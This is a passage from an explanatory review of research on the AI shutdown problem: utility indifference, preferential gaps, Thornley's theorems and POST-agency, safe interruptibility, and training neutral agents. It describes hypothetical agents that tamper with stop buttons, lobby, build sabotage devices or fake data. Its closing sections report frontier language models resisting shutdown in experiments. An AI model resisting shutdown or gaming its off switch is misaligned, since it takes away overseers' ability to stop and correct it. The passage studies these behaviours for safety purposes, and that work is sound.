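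Holtman proved that, in a wide range of simulated worlds, his agent acts exactly like one that follows its normal goal before the press (apart from the new penalty) and like one that follows the new goal afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent always manages to keep its reward function intact, that the scores don't depend on which agent is using them, and that the rest of the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent contains.

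Holtman did not prove that the agent leaves the button alone. If pressing or disabling the button reduced a step's output by 1 per cent, the agent did neither. If it made no difference to output, the agent was indifferent, and if it raised output by 1 per cent, the agent did one or the other. Designers therefore have to ensure that tampering reduces output. Holtman suggests that an operations centre keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and that the agent treat a lack of permission as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal the centre's secret key or break the encryption.

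Holtman found a failure when he dropped the third condition. The agent could build a device that reads the agent's reward function and sabotages electric production if it finds only the new goal there. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent always has the full combined function, but it does go off in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate its penalty. This shrinks the penalty, so the agent gains when the button is pressed. In the simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman's improved correction gives the imagined agent the full function too, which removes the gain and makes the last two conditions unnecessary.

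The first condition is harder to do without. When Holtman let an outsider offer the agent extra petrol cars in return for deleting the correction, it refused four cars and accepted six. A fine of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the offer needed to 5,006 cars. But a fine that large can make an agent spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites, and it lets anyone who threatens to alter the agent's reward function extort a couple of cars from it.

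Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extended the method from a stop button to an input terminal through which people can keep improving the agent's goal. He also found a case where an agent that meets all six requirements still does some lobbying for other reasons.

Holtman considered the main open points of the 2015 paper resolved. Carey and Everitt later grouped his method with other forms of utility indifference and said that no algorithm yet met all the informal criteria for corrigibility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites the 2015 paper for the view that nobody knows how to build an agent that stays indifferent to correction. These claims are compatible because Holtman's proof covers a formal list of requirements, in worlds that meet his conditions, and that list doesn't include the informal ban on deceiving or manipulating the programmers.

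Newer proposals make keeping the off switch working a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent a separate reward of 1 if its switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and ranks this above the agent's task. No gain in the task, however large, can make up for a broken switch. This strict ranking seems to encourage the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about, because even a tiny increase in the chance that the switch works outranks any amount of progress on the task.

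## Equal value compared with having no preference

Utility indifference gives shutdown and continued operation the same value. But an agent can also lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally, which decision theorists call a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option makes an indifferent agent prefer that option, while an agent with a preferential gap still has no preference.

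Suppose a coffee robot has no preference between stopping at noon, with 4 cups made, and running until evening, with 8. Its owner then raises the evening total to 9. If the robot was indifferent, it now prefers to keep running. If it had a preferential gap, it still has no preference between stopping and running, even though it prefers making 9 cups by evening to making 8.

| The robot's choice | Indifferent robot | Robot with a gap |
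|---|---|---|
| Noon with 4 cups, or evening with 8 | No preference | No preference |
| Noon with 4 cups, or evening with 9 | Evening | No preference |
| Noon with 5 cups, or evening with 8 | Noon | No preference |
| Evening with 8 cups, or evening with 9 | 9 cups | 9 cups |

People seem to have such gaps. Thornley's *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* gives the example of a person choosing between a career as an accountant and one in the circus. At some pair of salaries she has no preference, and a dollar more for either job wouldn't change that. But she would be indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three $1 bills, because adding a fourth bill to either one would make her prefer it.

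A utility function can't produce a gap, because it gives every option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Decision theorists call preferences without gaps "complete".

The difference matters because indifference requires the values of stopping and continuing to match exactly. If the robot values stopping at noon as highly as making 8 cups, then finds it can make 9 by evening, it has a reason to tamper with its switch. A robot with a wide enough gap in its preferences has no such reason whether it can make 8, 9 or 900 cups, so nobody has to keep working out what continued operation would be worth.

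### What the agent should be willing to pay for

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online post, argues that people who want a safe and useful agent are already asking for a gap in its preferences. To be useful, the robot should make some effort to end the evening with 9 cups instead of 8. But it should make no effort to swap a noon stop for an evening with either 8 or 9 cups, or the reverse.

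No complete ranking of the three outcomes fits the robot's behaviour, whatever its program looks like inside. The robot won't give up anything to move between the noon stop and the 8-cup evening, so a complete ranking must place them equally. The same goes for the noon stop and the 9-cup evening. The two evenings must then rank equally too, but the robot will give something up to get from one to the other. One could instead drop the assumption that rankings are transitive (if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z), but the post doesn't explore that.

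Armstrong's correction avoids the contradiction by splitting the noon stop into two outcomes. Stopping when the robot would otherwise have made 8 cups is worth 8, and stopping when it would otherwise have made 9 is worth 9. Each stop now has the same value as its own alternative, and the ranking is complete and consistent.

In return, the robot cares how many cups it would have made if it hadn't been stopped, which doesn't matter to its designers. Both stops leave the owner with 4 cups, yet the robot prefers the one that interrupts the more productive work. It would even rather be stopped when it was on course to make 9 cups than carry on and make 8. The same fault leads an indifferent agent to plan as though nobody will ever stop it.

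### Thornley's three theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proved three theorems about what an agent with complete preferences would do to its shutdown button, a question the argument about payments doesn't answer.

The first theorem covers situations in which an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, or the reverse, it will reliably act on that preference. As Thorstad sets out, the proof makes six assumptions:

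- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between two prospects to which it is indifferent.
- It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.
- It cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

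The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about higher chances. Suppose the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 10 per cent chance if the agent interferes. Interfering raises the chance of the prospect the agent prefers from 50 to 90 per cent, so it interferes. The final assumption rules out any objection to the act of interfering itself.

Thornley's second theorem is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have the preferences that lead to tampering. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the other options available. The talk gives a short proof of a simple version. Let *s* be a course of events in which the agent shuts down early, and let *l1* and *l2* be two in which it shuts down late. A useful agent must prefer some late courses to others, so suppose it prefers *l2* to *l1*.

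1. Suppose it has no preference between *s* and *l1*. Completeness rules out a gap, so it is indifferent. Since it prefers *l2* to *l1*, it also prefers *l2* to *s*, which gives it a reason to prevent a press.
2. Suppose instead that it has no preference between *s* and *l2*. It is again indifferent, so it prefers *s* to *l1*, which gives it a reason to cause a press.

The agent can therefore lack a preference between *s* and at most one of the two. If a robot distinguishes ten possible totals for the evening, it can be indifferent between a noon stop and at most one of them. Each of the other nine gives it a reason to tamper, either to cause the stop or to prevent it.

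According to the third theorem, an agent that gives up something now for a larger gain later will also give up something now to influence a later button press, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This theorem also depends on the agent having complete preferences. The result is discouraging because people want an agent patient enough to carry out long projects.

These theorems fully cover an agent that gives shutdown a fixed value, the case Soares and colleagues had treated in their Theorems 1 and 2. The history-matched utility also has complete preferences, so the robot still ranks some noon stops above or below some evenings. But it tampers only if the prospects with and without shutdown differ in value when it could act, and the correction makes those values equal. The robot violates the first assumption in the list if every noon stop is described as the same outcome,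 because the value it gives to stopping depends on what else it could have done. If each stop is described together with its history, the robot can satisfy the assumption and still have no reason to tamper.

### Caring about the request

Designers could also try to break the final assumption by training an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, for much the same reasons that Soares and colleagues rejected penalties. The agent might find a method of tampering that its trainers had missed, such as building a decoy button. A dislike strong enough during training might also fail to deter the agent when it meets an unusually large opportunity.

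Thorstad thinks the assumption fails even without special training. An agent that cares about people's preferences would distinguish a future where it blocks the button after a request to shut down from one where it complies. He argues that designers need to train in a separate dislike of tampering only if the agent would otherwise ignore such requests, and the theorem doesn't show that it would.

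He is right about what the theorem shows. But caring about requests will make the agent stop only if it cares more about them than about whatever it would lose by stopping. If respecting a request is worth 5 points to the agent and continuing is worth 8, it keeps running.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* assumes that the value of following a shutdown instruction adds to the value of the task. Under this assumption, a robot can be both useful and easy to shut down only if its preference about shutting down depends on the instruction it receives. The paper proposes giving that instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. The agent then has a very strong preference for obeying, whereas Thornley looks for an agent with no preference about when it stops.

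### Why indifferent agents make bad bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* finds a conflict between two conditions that both look desirable:

- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected utility than another given shutdown, and also given no shutdown, the agent prefers it.
- Sane pure bets: if two actions lead to the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

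Weak indifference says, in effect, that the agent won't give up utility to change the chance of shutdown. The proof uses a war between two countries and a courier who carries bets, but a reader suggested recasting it as a choice about shutdown. An agent can act in a way that looks alarming or safe. It can also start a long project, which pays only if it keeps running, or do work that people can interrupt without loss. With the proof's numbers, its four plans are:

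| Plan | Chance of shutdown | Utility if it keeps running | Utility if shut down | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, long project | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Alarming, interruptible work | 90% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Safe, interruptible work | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe, long project | 10% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Under sane pure bets, the agent prefers the alarming interruptible work to the alarming long project, because the interruptible work has the same chance of shutdown and higher expected utility. Under weak indifference, it prefers the safe interruptible work to the alarming interruptible work, since 0 is more than −0.1 and 1 is more than 0.9. Under sane pure bets, it prefers the safe long project to the safe interruptible work, with 0.8 against 0.1. But under weak indifference, it prefers the alarming long project to the safe long project, since 1 is more than 0.9 and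 0 is more than −0.1. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions in every case.

Weak indifference follows from a simpler idea, that the agent doesn't care about the chance of shutdown as such. Such an agent values two actions equally if they differ only in that chance. Suppose action A beats action B both with and without shutdown, and action C has A's results in each case but B's chance of shutdown. Sane pure bets implies that C is better than B. Since C differs from A only in the chance of shutdown, the agent values A and C equally, so A is also better than B.

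The proof applies this to the formula in *Corrigibility*. An agent that uses the formula is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button, so it has to accept some bad bets, such as one that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does.

Armstrong's version makes the same sacrifice, which is why his AI will risk losing 1,000 points in an explosion to gain 1. It never faces all four plans, because it can't change the odds of the quantum event X. But if those odds make shutdown 90 per cent likely whatever the agent does, it still chooses the long project over interruptible work, because the project yields 1 and the work −0.1 if it isn't shut down. The interruptible work has eight times the expected utility. Matching by history therefore doesn't avoid the result.

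The same reader questioned whether sane pure bets is desirable. He imagined an AI that has to improve human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that improves intelligence faster and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of shutdown is close to zero in both cases, and the virus scores higher on the AI's goal, so an AI that meets the condition would release the virus. This is a good objection to requiring the condition everywhere, since two plans can have the same chance of shutdown even when one of them keeps that chance low by manipulating people. The objection doesn't justify the paperclip bet, because that bet involves no manipulation.

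### Preferences only between futures of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) bases his own proposal on preferential gaps. A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's actions and their results, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition called POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories").

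Such an agent would choose at random between a short trajectory and a long one. Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces that choice, so it doesn't follow that the agent would resist shutdown at random. The chance of early shutdown might be 1 per cent if it resists and 99 per cent if it complies, but both lengths are possible either way. A competent agent gives no length a probability of zero, because an agent that did could never change its mind about that length, whatever it observed, and would accept a bet that lost everything if that length came about and won nothing otherwise.

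So the agent's actual choices are between gambles that cover the same set of lengths. Thornley adds a principle that he expects competent agents to follow, which is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one more likely. His example is an ice cream shop that gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. From this principle he proves that the agent is neutral, meaning it never gives anything up to shift probability between early and late shutdown.

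Suppose an agent wants only paperclips, and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting uses up one paperclip but probably delays the shutdown:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown is better whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent allows it.

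This rule does not decide between two plans when one is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. Suppose an agent can earn a dollar today, or nothing today and three dollars tomorrow if it is still running. With a few more assumptions, Thornley shows that the agent will add up the expected utility for each shutdown time and ignore how likely each time is. Earning the dollar today scores 1 + 1 = 2, and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Designers can also set how much each shutdown time counts, for example by giving early shutdown half the weight.

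Thornley's agent behaves as if it were certain that it can't affect when it will be shut down, while Armstrong's behaves as if it were certain that it won't be shut down at all. Even if shutdown tomorrow is almost certain, Armstrong's agent still makes investments that take years to yield returns. Thornley's agent doesn't have to, if its designers give early shutdown enough weight.

A neutral agent can also care about what happens after an early shutdown. In the construction example from Soares and colleagues, an indifferent agent leaves out the machines' stop command to gain 0.01 points. A neutral agent would include it, as long as it prefers less damage from runaway machines when comparing trajectories of the same length.

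Neutrality also doesn't make the agent careless of its own safety. Only a shutdown signal counts as ending a trajectory, so a robot that gets hit by a car wastes the rest of its trajectory but doesn't shorten it. In Thornley's example, a robot has an even chance of scoring 4 points or 0 if it crosses a busy road immediately, and scores 3 if it waits for a gap in the traffic, so it waits.

Neutrality doesn't avoid the impossibility result. With equal weights, the alarming long project scores 1 + 0 = 1 and the alarming interruptible work scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the agent chooses the long project even though it is 90 per cent likely to be shut down.

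### When a neutral agent misbehaves

The proof that a neutral agent allows shutdown assumes that resisting leaves the agent worse off for at least one length of time before shutdown and better off for none. Thornley thinks this almost always holds, because resistance takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. If tampering with the button left the agent better off no matter when shutdown happened, both a neutral agent and an indifferent one would tamper, so having no preference would offer no more protection than equal value.

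An agent might resist shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes giving the agent several shutdown mechanisms, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

The agent might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its power. Suppose it thinks that if it resists and is still running later, it must be able to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late, so the rule no longer favours compliance. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

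A neutral agent can also be reckless. For example, it might have to choose between earning one dollar honestly and stealing two. Stealing leads to shutdown 99 per cent of the time, and honest work only 1 per cent. If the agent keeps running, it earns another 100 dollars. Honest work therefore brings in 100 dollars on average, and stealing only 3. But the agent compares the two options separately for each length of time it could run, and stealing earns a dollar more in each case, so it steals. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but argues that the thief lets people switch it off, and they can then retrain it to count stealing as bad. That is reassuring for small thefts, but not if the agent's first act does irreversible harm.

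Managing the news is also a problem here. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent can earn 3 more dollars, and people will probably shut the agent down if it can earn them. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the extra money is available. The robot raises the agent's average earnings from 2.50 to 3.33 dollars in the cases where shutdown comes late, and leaves them at 2 dollars in the cases where it comes early, so the agent builds the robot if it is free. If the robot costs a dollar, the averages with it fall to 2.33 and 1 dollars, both lower than without it, and the agent doesn't build it.

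But a cost of one dollar deters the agent only because the prize is small. If the agent stood to earn 300 dollars instead of 3, the robot would raise its average for late shutdown from 52 dollars to about 134, and the agent would accept losing a dollar in the early cases. Thornley adds that the agent would build the robot in the cheapest way, without paying to hide it, so people would probably notice and shut the agent down. This protection fails if the cheapest way happens to be secret, but he expects that the agent would then do something fairly harmless, such as arranging to shut itself down after all but the very best news.

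### The loss of usefulness

Thorstad's main complaint is that making the agent safe makes it perform poorly. He describes a game in which an agent collects coins on a small grid. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent has no preference between two steps and five, so it often takes whatever it can reach in two, however many coins the extra steps would make available.

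He compares it to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he is going to be jailed, he is better off not having paid. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley considers a similar case where a shady character asks for ten dollars to protect your car. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windscreen than save the money and lose the windscreen. His agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so its reasoning contains no mistake.

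This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but the agent is still less useful to its owner, who wants the extra coins. That loss comes with the safety property, because an agent that worked to extend its running time whenever that was useful would also work to prevent shutdown. The size of the loss in practice depends on how often good work requires the agent to influence when it will be shut down, which is probably rare for most tasks that people would give it.

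### Whether the gaps would last

An agent with gaps in its preferences seems easy to exploit. Suppose the coffee robot can have an evening stop with 9 cups. A trader offers it a noon stop instead, and it may accept because it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers an evening stop with 8 cups, and it may accept that too. It would then have lost a cup through two swaps it had no reason to refuse.

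The robot can avoid ending up with something worse than it gave up by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it. If it swaps the 9-cup evening for the noon stop, it must then refuse to swap the noon stop for the 8-cup evening. But a robot that always refuses that swap acts as though it prefers the noon stop to the 8-cup evening, which removes part of its lack of preference.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that agents would have a reason to close their gaps even without a trader. Suppose 50 per cent of the robot's days end in a noon stop, 10 per cent in a 9-cup evening and 40 per cent in an 8-cup evening. The robot could commit to causing a noon stop on some days that would have brought 8 cups, and to preventing one on an equal number of days when it could make 9. It might then make 9 cups on 40 per cent of days and 8 cups on 10 per cent. Noon stops would be as frequent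 as before and the evenings would be better, so the robot would prefer this result.

It is still harmful, because the owner wants to choose which days the robot stops. The robot now stops on days when she wants it running and runs on days when she wants it off. This is called "trammelling", a term from Sami Petersen's earlier work on incomplete preferences, which prompted the post.

Thornley replied in the discussion of the post that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. He argued that the agent already prefers to allow shutdown because resisting uses up resources, and that trammelling would first require the agent to choose between a guaranteed short trajectory and a guaranteed long one, which competent agents never have to do. Petersen said his results showed that some gaps would always remain, and that his rule would not lead the agent to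 shift probability between outcomes separated by a gap. The post's author became reasonably optimistic, but warned that choosing a different decision rule doesn't by itself settle what the agent would use resources to bring about.

Another commenter doubted that resistance always uses up something the agent values. The agent might have idle computing time. Inventing data for its operators might take less effort than gathering real data. And if the button needs maintenance, letting it fail would take less effort than maintaining it. I think the last case is the hardest to answer. A neutral agent won't give up anything to change when shutdown comes, so, like an indifferent agent, it won't repair a broken button.

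In his 2025 paper, Thornley relies on gaps in the agent's preferences mainly during training, when designers can offer the agent a choice between a trajectory that is sure to be short and one that is sure to be long. Once the agent is deployed, every option leaves some chance of every length, and the agent's preferences between those options are complete. The objection that the gaps will close then matters much less, because the agent no longer faces choices that involve them.

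These complete preferences are also open to a money pump, because they break the rule that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two an agent prefers. An agent that saw this danger might change its own preferences, possibly into ones that favour resisting shutdown. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. Thornley also expects the agent to make them openly, since it won't give anything up to avoid being caught and shut down.

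## What has been tried in learning systems

Armstrong's correction changes a utility function, so it needs an agent that has one. Most current AI systems get their behaviour from training, and nobody writes down what each outcome is worth to them. Even where a program has an official goal, as in Dmytry's chess example, the shortcuts that choose its moves may never refer to that goal. Researchers who work with learning systems have therefore tried other ways to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, by changing how it learns from interruptions or what it earns rewards for.

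### Interruptions that teach the agent nothing

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could keep interrupting such an agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside. If we treat each job as a single choice, a trip outside is worth 1 without interruptions but 0.5 on average with them. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the boxes outside more important.

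Armstrong's earlier method would have compensated the robot for each lost box. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat the interruption as a change in the robot's own behaviour. When somebody presses the button, the robot's program switches to a separate policy, such as stopping at once, and the robot records the stop as if it had chosen it. It correctly learns that stopping outside brings no reward, and its estimate of the reward for carrying a box stays the same.

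This is only half of the solution, because the robot might still conclude that going outside leads to stopping. Whether it does depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard rules, both keep an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, and update it after every step:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of next action)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much it discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes.

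Suppose the robot currently values going outside at 0.8 and has correctly learned that carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Let α be 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ be 1. The robot goes outside, which earns no immediate reward, and somebody interrupts it.

Q-learning: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 0.82

Sarsa: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 + 0) = 0.72

Q-learning's estimate keeps rising towards 1, so the robot continues to go outside. Sarsa's estimate settles at around 0.5 if people interrupt half the trips, so the robot prefers the 0.6 it can earn indoors.

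Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a version called Safe Sarsa, which updates its estimate using the next action that the robot's own policy would have chosen without the interruption. The robot stopped, but it would otherwise have carried the box, so the estimate rises to 0.82, as in Q-learning.

An agent that learns this way eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. Armstrong's indifferent AI does the same, but this learning method doesn't require anyone to calculate the value of shutdown.

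### Why some button presses must fail

If people interrupted the robot on every trip, it would never carry a box and so never learn what one is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a button press fail at random, and make failures rarer as the agent gains experience. Under one of their schedules, a press could take effect 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits to a situation, and 99 per cent of the time after 10,000. Armstrong's 2010 proposal uses a random event X in a similar way. X occasionally blocks the shutdown signal, which gives the agent a case in which it keeps operating.

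The guarantee is that any distortion interruptions cause in the agent's choices eventually disappears. For Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, the proof assumes a world with a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can always get back to. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but they offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

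"Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes that the designers have written a correct reward function, whereas Armstrong originally proposed indifference as a safeguard for an AI whose goals might be wrong. The paper also leaves out interruptions that the agent should prepare for. If people switch a robot off at 2 am every night, they want it to put down whatever it is carrying beforehand, but an agent that ignores future interruptions has no reason to do so.

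The result also does not cover an agent that can rewrite its own program. The proofs treat the interruption mechanism as a fixed part of the agent. An agent that could edit its code would have no incentive to remove the mechanism just to avoid interruptions, but it would also have no incentive to keep it, and might delete it to make the program slightly faster.

The most important restriction for current systems is on the learning method. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safe. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, say that the approach doesn't work with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action. They cite a 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues in a small simulated world with an off switch. An agent trained with Rainbow,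 a method descended from Q-learning, allowed the shutdown, while one trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it. This is a serious gap because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

Thornley and colleagues add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still generalise badly and resist shutdown in a situation it hasn't met before.

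### Rewarding variety in episode length

Thornley's proposal, an agent with no preference about when it is shut down, works with policy-gradient methods. He and his colleagues train agents in gridworlds, small simulated mazes with coins to collect. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps, unless the agent moves onto a button that delays the end. In their main example, a run lasts four steps and the button adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

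An ordinary reward would teach the agent to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues instead group many runs of the same maze together and reduce the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In run number i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The constant λ is less than 1, usually 0.9.

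Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, because the best coin then earns 1 before the discount at any length. The discount penalises choosing the same length repeatedly. Suppose two lengths are available and the agent has chosen the long one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth run, the best coin earns 0.9² = 0.81 if the agent chooses the long run again and 1/0.81 = 1.23 if it chooses the short one. If the agent had chosen each length twice, the best coin would earn 1 at either length. If it always chose the long run, the best coin would earn only about 0.2 in its 32nd run.

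The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under this rule does both. In their experiments, simple agents that stored a separate policy entry for each situation learned to behave this way over 131,072 runs. They didn't need many more runs to become good at collecting coins than agents with an ordinary reward did.

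### Mazes the agents had not seen

Those agents were trained in a single maze and never tested on a new one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) therefore trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 others. They used two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, and for comparison also trained agents whose reward was only the value of the coins.

The experiments scored agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the run length it has chosen. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice and 1 if it chooses each half the time. A split of 79 to 21 scores about 0.75.

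| Agent | Usefulness in new mazes | Neutrality in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, reward for variety | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, reward for variety | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The neutral agents also did better on usefulness than the ordinary agents, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had scored higher in the training mazes, so the neutral agents' random choices may have kept them from overfitting to those mazes.

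This result doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint that neutral agents perform worse, because the usefulness score compares each agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the length it chose. An agent that takes the best coin in a short run gets the maximum score, even if a much larger coin was available in a long run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and plan to test how well such agents pursue their goals overall.

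### The same training in language models

Cullen and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They described mazes in words and gave the model five courses of action to choose from. On 1,000 new prompts, the trained model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times. A version trained with the ordinary reward chose the best long run every time.

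The near-even split is evidence of a preferential gap rather than indifference, because the model chose almost at random even though the long run's coin was always worth 1 to 25 points more.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, an updated account of the work, describes a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts covered 40 kinds of task, and the test prompts used different ones. After training, the average probability that Qwen gave the long option fell from 99.5 to 49 per cent, and Llama's fell from 79 to 50 per cent.

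The more important test was whether the models would accept a loss in order to influence when they were shut down. In 500 further prompts, each model could leave its chances of shutdown unchanged or make a later shutdown more likely. Influencing shutdown always raised the model's expected score but lowered its score for any given length of run. A model that maximised its expected score would therefore influence shutdown, and a neutral one would not.

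| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts on which this was the most likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

The training prompts contained no choices of this kind, so the models generalised in the direction that Thornley's theory predicts. But a neutral agent would never choose to influence shutdown here, and the trained Qwen model still gives that option a probability of 30 per cent. If it picked its answers at random according to these probabilities, as language models often do, it would try to delay its shutdown about three times in ten.

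Other prompts tested whether the models had learned neutrality or a simpler habit of leaving shutdown alone. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score for every length of run, and was close to indifferent when this didn't affect its score. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases, so it seems to have learned something closer to the simpler habit. In an earlier test, where the model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run, training reduced the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

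All of these models answered multiple-choice questions about shutdown rather than carrying out long tasks that somebody might really interrupt. We also can't tell from these experiments whether neutrality would survive in a capable agent with bad goals, which is the case it is meant for. Training an agent to be reliably neutral might be as hard as training it to want what people want. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train, because trainers can see exactly how long a run lasted and so can always reward the right behaviour.

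A reader asked in the discussion whether a neutral agent might create other agents that were not neutral. The reply was that nothing in the agent's preferences rules this out, but that the easiest way for an AI to make another agent is to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too.

### Do current models resist shutdown?

Whether language models need any of this training depends partly on how they behave without it. The largest test is the one Thorstad finds unconvincing, in which thirteen models worked on a series of mathematics problems. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, ran it and described it in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports more than 100,000 trials in total.

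OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nearly always allowed the shutdown when plainly instructed to, but xAI's Grok 4 did so less reliably. When the researchers added that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials. This fell to 2 per cent once they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Models were also less likely to comply when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. In the most extreme case, a model interfered in 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

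According to ScienceAlert, the Palisade researchers thought these models were more likely trying to finish their task than acting on a desire to survive. That would make the models resemble the coffee robot, which resists shutdown only because it can't make coffee while it is off. The press reported the findings as signs of a will to live. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, for example, described a possible "survival drive".

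In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) attributed shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions. The resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models the reason for the shutdown, which was that people were going to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system.

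This last result is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive, since a model that had one should resist most when it learns that it is about to be deleted. But an earlier version of the Palisade study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), found that the rate of resistance also depended on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their clearer instructions would work everywhere, and they accept that resistance might reappear in a modified test or with more trials.

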